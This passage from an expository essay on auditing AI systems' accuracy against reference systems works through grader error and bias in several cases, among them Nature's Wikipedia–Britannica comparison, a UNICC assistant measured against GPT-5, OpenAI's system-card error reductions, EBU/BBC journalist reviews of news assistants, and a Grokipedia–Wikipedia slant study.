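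Even these intervals may be too narrow. Opoku and Banahene found that the formula can understate the uncertainty when few of the sampled questions show any difference, and the "both right" sample contains only six pairs that differ. Their safer bound, which makes no assumption about the distribution, would be ±19 points, too wide to be useful here.

Each pair needs a label for each system's answer, although one lookup is enough when the answers are the same. If the auditor in this example checked only A's answers, A's accuracy would fall from the grader's 78% to 70.4%, and A would appear to trail B by 1.6 points because B would keep the grader's uncorrected 72%. Checking B's answers as well lowers B to 69.7% and puts A 0.7 points ahead. Checkers should not see the grader's marks or know which system wrote an answer, since either could influence their verdicts.

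The auditor could cut the standard error from 1.6 to 1.4 points with the same 350 checks by checking 160 of the "both right" pairs, 135 of the disagreements and 55 of the "both wrong" pairs. A random sample that ignored the grader's marks would need about 510 pairs to be as precise. The best split depends on how often the grader errs in each group, so the auditor would need a small pilot sample to find it.

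## Audits of deployed assistants against a reference system

In the best-known paired accuracy audit, the journal Nature compared Wikipedia's science entries with Encyclopædia Britannica's in 2005. Nature and Britannica then argued over whether a comparison can be right when its graders make mistakes. Audits of AI systems raise the same question, which is harder to answer because the grader is often related to one of the systems.

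### Wikipedia against Britannica

For *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), Nature's news staff sent specialists 50 pairs of entries, each pair covering the same topic on the Wikipedia and Britannica websites. Each specialist reviewed one pair without knowing which entry came from which site, looking for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. From 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

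Nature concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) objected that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Both descriptions fit the figures, since Wikipedia had about one more inaccuracy per entry, a difference of 32%. A single topic, the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, accounts for 11 of the 39 extra inaccuracies, because the specialist who reviewed it found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without that pair, the gap falls to 0.7 per entry.

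Britannica complained mainly that nobody had checked the reviewers. One had wrongly corrected the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone. Another wanted "early Homo sapiens" changed to "Homo heidelbergensis", although Britannica said that many specialists do not make that distinction. Nature (2006) replied that some of the reviewers' criticisms might be wrong, but that this did not matter for the comparison because the reviewers did not know the source of either text and treated both the same way.

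The paired difference is accurate only if the reviewers made the same number of false criticisms of each encyclopaedia. If they made 40 of each, the true totals are 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, and the gap is still 39. Britannica's own error count would be far too high, which is what upset its editors, but the difference would be right. If 40% of the criticisms of each were false, the totals would be 97 and 74, and the gap would shrink to 23. If the reviewers erred only about Britannica, the gap would be larger than 39. Nature noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points, so if Britannica was right about all of those and the reviewers made no mistakes about Wikipedia, the gap could be as large as 100.

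Treating both texts the same way can still produce unequal errors. Nature excerpted articles from both encyclopaedias for some reviewers to keep the lengths comparable. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to Britannica's 6,000-word article on lipids, and reported as missing material that the rest of the article covered. Hiding the source can't prevent this, because the text was incomplete before the reviewer saw it. It also can't prevent a reviewer who prefers one term from favouring whichever encyclopaedia uses it.

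### A United Nations assistant against GPT-5

In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) was preparing to release. The assistant answers questions about World Bank documents by searching them and passing relevant passages to Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The reference system used OpenAI's GPT-5 with the same software and document search. The paper calls the evaluation independent, but its authors work at UNICC and at EPFL, the Swiss university that helped to develop Apertus. Neither institution had an obvious reason to make Apertus look bad, which makes the unfavourable result somewhat more credible.

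Software used the documents to write two sets of questions for the factual test, with an answer key for each question. The 189 questions in the first set each asked for a single fact from one document. The other 136 were meant to test whether a system could combine facts from different passages.

Two graders, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then marked each answer against the key, without seeing the documents. (The paper gives Sonnet's version as 4.5 in one place and 4.6 in another.) An answer was correct if it did not contradict the key and also conveyed its main content. The headline result, a deficit of 15.7 points on single facts and 27.2 points on combined facts, is the average of two rather different verdicts:

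| Questions | Grader | Apertus correct | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 85.2% | 21.2 points |
| Single facts | Claude Sonnet | 74.1% | 84.1% | 10.0 points |
| Combined facts | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 87.5% | 36.0 points |
| Combined facts | Claude Sonnet | 65.4% | 83.8% | 18.4 points |

GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5, gave GPT-5 a lead over Apertus about twice as large as Claude did. The two graders nearly agreed on GPT-5's score, but GPT-4o scored Apertus 10 to 14 points lower than Claude did. This is what one would expect if GPT-4o favoured GPT-5, since a grader can bias the comparison towards a reference system it is related to.

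We would also expect this if Claude were worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If each grader had the same error rates for both systems and Claude's J were half of GPT-4o's, Claude's grades would show half the lead that GPT-4o's do. The true leads would then be at least 21 and 36 points, and the headline would understate them.

The published acceptance rates and the graders' kappas allow a partial check of whether both graders treated the two systems alike. They imply that, on single facts, Claude accepted 28 of the 68 Apertus answers that GPT-4o rejected, but only 5 of the 28 GPT-5 answers that GPT-4o rejected. On combined facts, Claude accepted 30 of 66 for Apertus and 5 of 17 for GPT-5. If both graders treated the systems alike, one would expect Claude to accept a larger share of GPT-5's rejected answers, because a larger share of them should be correct. Claude accepted a smaller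 share, so at least one grader probably had different error rates for the two systems. The counts are small, and they cannot show which grader it was.

Shared falsehoods are an unlikely cause, because the graders had a key and few models will have learned a popular misconception about the size of a World Bank grant to Comoros. The graders disagreed mostly about omissions. Both found that at least 81.6% of each system's answers contradicted nothing in the key. On combined facts, every Apertus answer that GPT-4o marked as failing had left out key content, and at most 18.4% of all Apertus's answers also contradicted the key. With GPT-4o as the grader, an audit that counted only false statements would therefore have found a lead of at most 18.4 points, about half of the reported 36.

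Some of the false statements were serious. When asked about support for three countries, Apertus attributed Comoros's $5.4 million grant to Madagascar and Mozambique's $125 million grant to Comoros, then made up a figure for Mozambique. GPT-5 got all three right. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning between each answer and the key was barely affected by such mistakes, scoring the two systems 1.4 points apart on single facts and 0.6 points apart on combined ones.

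The human check was weak. One person marked a sample of 90 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 54.4% and with Claude on 58.9%, when a coin toss would give about 50%. Dandapani and colleagues explain that a question can have several valid answers, so strict and lenient readings diverge. They also chose the sample by category, so it may contain more hard cases than the full set. They therefore advise against treating the accuracy figures as absolute. The difference in accuracy between the systems calls for the same caution, because they report agreement for each grader but not for each system.

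The two graders disagreed on 105 of the 650 answers across both question sets. Having people mark only those 105 would show which grader was closer to the truth.

A second test in the same audit is more convincing. The assistant is supposed to decline questions that its documents cannot answer. GPT-5 declined 72.2% of questions that were on topic but unanswerable and 86.5% of unrelated trivia questions, while Apertus declined 22.6% and 35.0%. GPT-4o was the only grader, but a person who checked 80 of its labels agreed with 70, finding errors in 7 of the 40 refusal labels and 3 of the 40 answer labels. If those error rates held for both systems, GPT-5's leads of 50 and 52 points would fall to 37 and 39. Training overlap hardly matters in this test because recognising a refusal requires no factual knowledge.

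UNICC can use a comparison of both models in the same software to decide which one to install. The comparison is less informative about how the assistant would compare with a product such as ChatGPT, because the software changes how GPT-5 behaves. On 110 questions from another part of the audit that each opened with a true statement, GPT-5 matched the answer key 21.8% of the time in the UNICC software and 67.3% of the time without any document search.

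### New models against their predecessors

Developers often use a model's predecessor as the reference system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 and the faster version with GPT-4o. OpenAI reports the results mainly as percentage reductions in errors.

One test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model grader with web access checked the responses for factual errors. By its count, the share of claims containing an error was 65% smaller for the reasoning version than for o3, and 26% smaller for the faster version than for GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major error was 78% and 44% smaller in the same two comparisons.

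To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently check claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Staff then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people. That is plausible for a grader that can search the web, but reviewing only disagreements cannot reveal errors that both missed. OpenAI also reports a single agreement rate, which could hide a difference in agreement between the models.

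For a second test, OpenAI used LongFact prompts, which request detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore prompts, which request biographies. Here o3 graded the responses by listing the claims in each one and checking them in batches of ten with a web search. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

o3, the predecessor, was therefore grading its own answers. If what it had learned in training influenced its verdicts, GPT-5's improvement would have looked smaller, so this conflict of interest counts in favour of the result. Web access should also have reduced that influence.

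A different conflict could favour GPT-5 if OpenAI trained it with a grader similar to the one in this test. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then reported lower sycophancy. It says it also focused on reducing factual errors in training, but does not say whether it used a grader like o3 to do so.

The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, where every question has an answer key and the models had no web access. The two rates in OpenAI's table appear to be shares of all questions, because they never add up to more than 100%:

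| New model and predecessor | Correct, new | Correct, old | Wrong, new | Wrong, old | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reasoning version and o3 | 55% | 54% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-5 faster version and GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 47% | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-5 small reasoning version and o4-mini | 22% | 24% | 26% | 75% | 65% |

The small model made 65% fewer errors than its predecessor, o4-mini, while getting slightly fewer questions right. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half of the questions, whereas o4-mini answered nearly all of them. This helps users, who would rather hear that a model doesn't know than get a false answer. But a reader who saw only "65% fewer errors" might well conclude that the small model knew more.

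In long answers, a model can also lower its error rate by leaving out doubtful details or adding safe ones, because LongFact and FActScore, as OpenAI used them, measure the share of claims that are false. The UNICC audit, by contrast, failed answers for leaving out information. Caution would therefore improve a model's results in OpenAI's test and worsen them in UNICC's, even if neither grader made mistakes.

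The choice of predecessor matters too. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.2, the reasoning versions of three successive models had these error rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, but in any series of models, an improvement looks larger when the reference is a version that was worse than its predecessor.

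When errors are this rare, small grading mistakes can also distort the percentage reduction. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of claims from both models. The true rates would then be about 1.0% for GPT-5.1 and 0.3% for GPT-5.2, a reduction of 70%, though the difference would still be 0.7 percentage points. If the grader instead wrongly flagged an extra 0.7% of GPT-5.1's claims and none of GPT-5.2's, perhaps because of how GPT-5.1 phrases things, grading error would account for the whole improvement. The grader agrees with people on three quarters of claims, which is far too low a rate to rule this out.

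A developer could deal with most of these problems by publishing the percentage together with both models' rates, the share of questions each model declined, and the grader's agreement with people for each model separately.

### Journalists as graders

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a project by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC that used human graders. In June and July 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions to all four assistants, and some added questions about their own countries. The evaluators found a significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of responses.

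This claim is about an absolute rate, and it covers more than factual errors. A response could fail because it gave no source for a key claim, presented opinion as fact or left out an important viewpoint. An issue rate of 45% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 45% of the assistant's responses contained factual errors.

The journalists caught errors that a closed-book model grader might have missed. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot, relying on a 2023 news article, said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden, which had joined in 2024. A grader whose training data ended before these changes could easily have marked both answers correct. Perplexity said that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, but he spent four of those years as prime minister. One of its sources had said that he had ruled for 25 years, a common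 shorthand that a model grader might well have learned too.

Human graders differ in severity. The Spanish broadcaster's evaluator objected when ChatGPT said that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source implied that he lacked "preparation". A more lenient evaluator might have accepted the wording. But each broadcaster evaluated all four assistants, so a strict broadcaster lowered all four scores, and comparing the assistants within each broadcaster would remove much of that effect.

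Comparing the four assistants with one another cannot show how strict the evaluators were overall. That would require a reference source outside the four. If the evaluators had applied the same criteria to, say, short explanatory articles written by people, readers could have seen how far 45% was above the rate for ordinary journalism. Nature's readers could at least see that Britannica had errors too. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since the assistants draw on their reporting and may misrepresent it.

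### Grokipedia against Wikipedia

A more recent audit again used Wikipedia as the reference system, but its graders were language models and it measured political slant instead of accuracy. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its language model Grok. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected both encyclopaedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four models rated each article separately on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy and had no answer key.

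All four found Grokipedia more biased. The table shows the average size of the ratings, ignoring their direction:

| Grader | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 |
| Grok 4 | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 |

The graders all found a difference in the same direction, but the largest difference is nearly six times the smallest. The levels vary as much. DeepSeek rated 87% of all articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the amount of bias an auditor reported using a single grader would depend heavily on which grader they chose.

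Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference, and Grok belongs to the family of models that wrote Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that Grok may be lenient or may not distinguish well between articles. But it used non-neutral ratings more often than Mistral and DeepSeek did, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of every other grader. Leniency towards its own family's writing would explain the small difference better, though this is a guess, because the other three graders also differ a lot from one another.

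Even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, but this only shows that any favouritism towards its own work was too weak to reverse the result. It does not show, as Vlahos and colleagues argue, that the slant must come from the articles and not the graders. All four graders could share a bias towards Wikipedia, since they were probably all trained on it and may have learned to treat its tone and choice of emphasis as neutral. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This shows that the definition was not responsible for the result, but the graders may have learned much the same standard in training.

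Article length is another possible cause. Each article received one overall rating, and a longer article has more room for a sentence that a grader considers biased. Earlier studies found Grokipedia's articles to be much longer than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles have since become shorter but still averaged about 6,500 words in this sample. The analysis does not adjust for length.

The finding about which politicians each encyclopaedia favours is better protected against grader bias. For each politician, Vlahos and colleagues subtracted the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating and tested whether the difference depended on the positions of the politician's party, coded by human experts. A grader that overestimated how favourable articles about right-wing politicians were would raise both ratings, and the subtraction would remove this bias. Grokipedia's articles were still relatively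 more favourable to the economic right, by 0.226 rating points for each standard deviation. Wikipedia's were relatively more favourable to politicians from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people, by 0.172 points. Grader bias could produce this pattern only if it depended on both the politician's views and the encyclopaedia, for example if graders noticed praise for right-wing politicians more readily in Grokipedia's style of writing.

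Nobody has compared these ratings with human ones. Vlahos and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest having people rate a sample of the articles.

### Training overlap remains untested

None of these audits isolates the effect of training overlap or shows that pairing removed it. In the UNICC audit, overlap probably had little effect, because the graders had an answer key and the documents were obscure. OpenAI's graders could search the web in both tests of long responses. Nature and the broadcasters used human graders. The Grokipedia graders had only their training to rely on, and it probably included one of the two encyclopaedias, but there is no answer key for slant, and nobody collected trusted ratings.

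The broadcasters' data could support a direct test. Journalists have marked four assistants' responses to the same questions, including some whose correct answers had recently changed. A researcher could give the accuracy questions to two closed-book graders, one trained before those changes and one after, and have both mark the same responses. For each pair of assistants, the researcher could then compare the difference in scores from each grader with the difference in the journalists' scores. If pairing removes the effect of outdated beliefs, the older grader's differences should be about as accurate as the newer one's, even though its scores for each assistant are further off. Thirty questions are too few for a firm answer, so the test would need many more. It would also need some questions whose correct answers had not changed, because graders of different ages also differ in ability.
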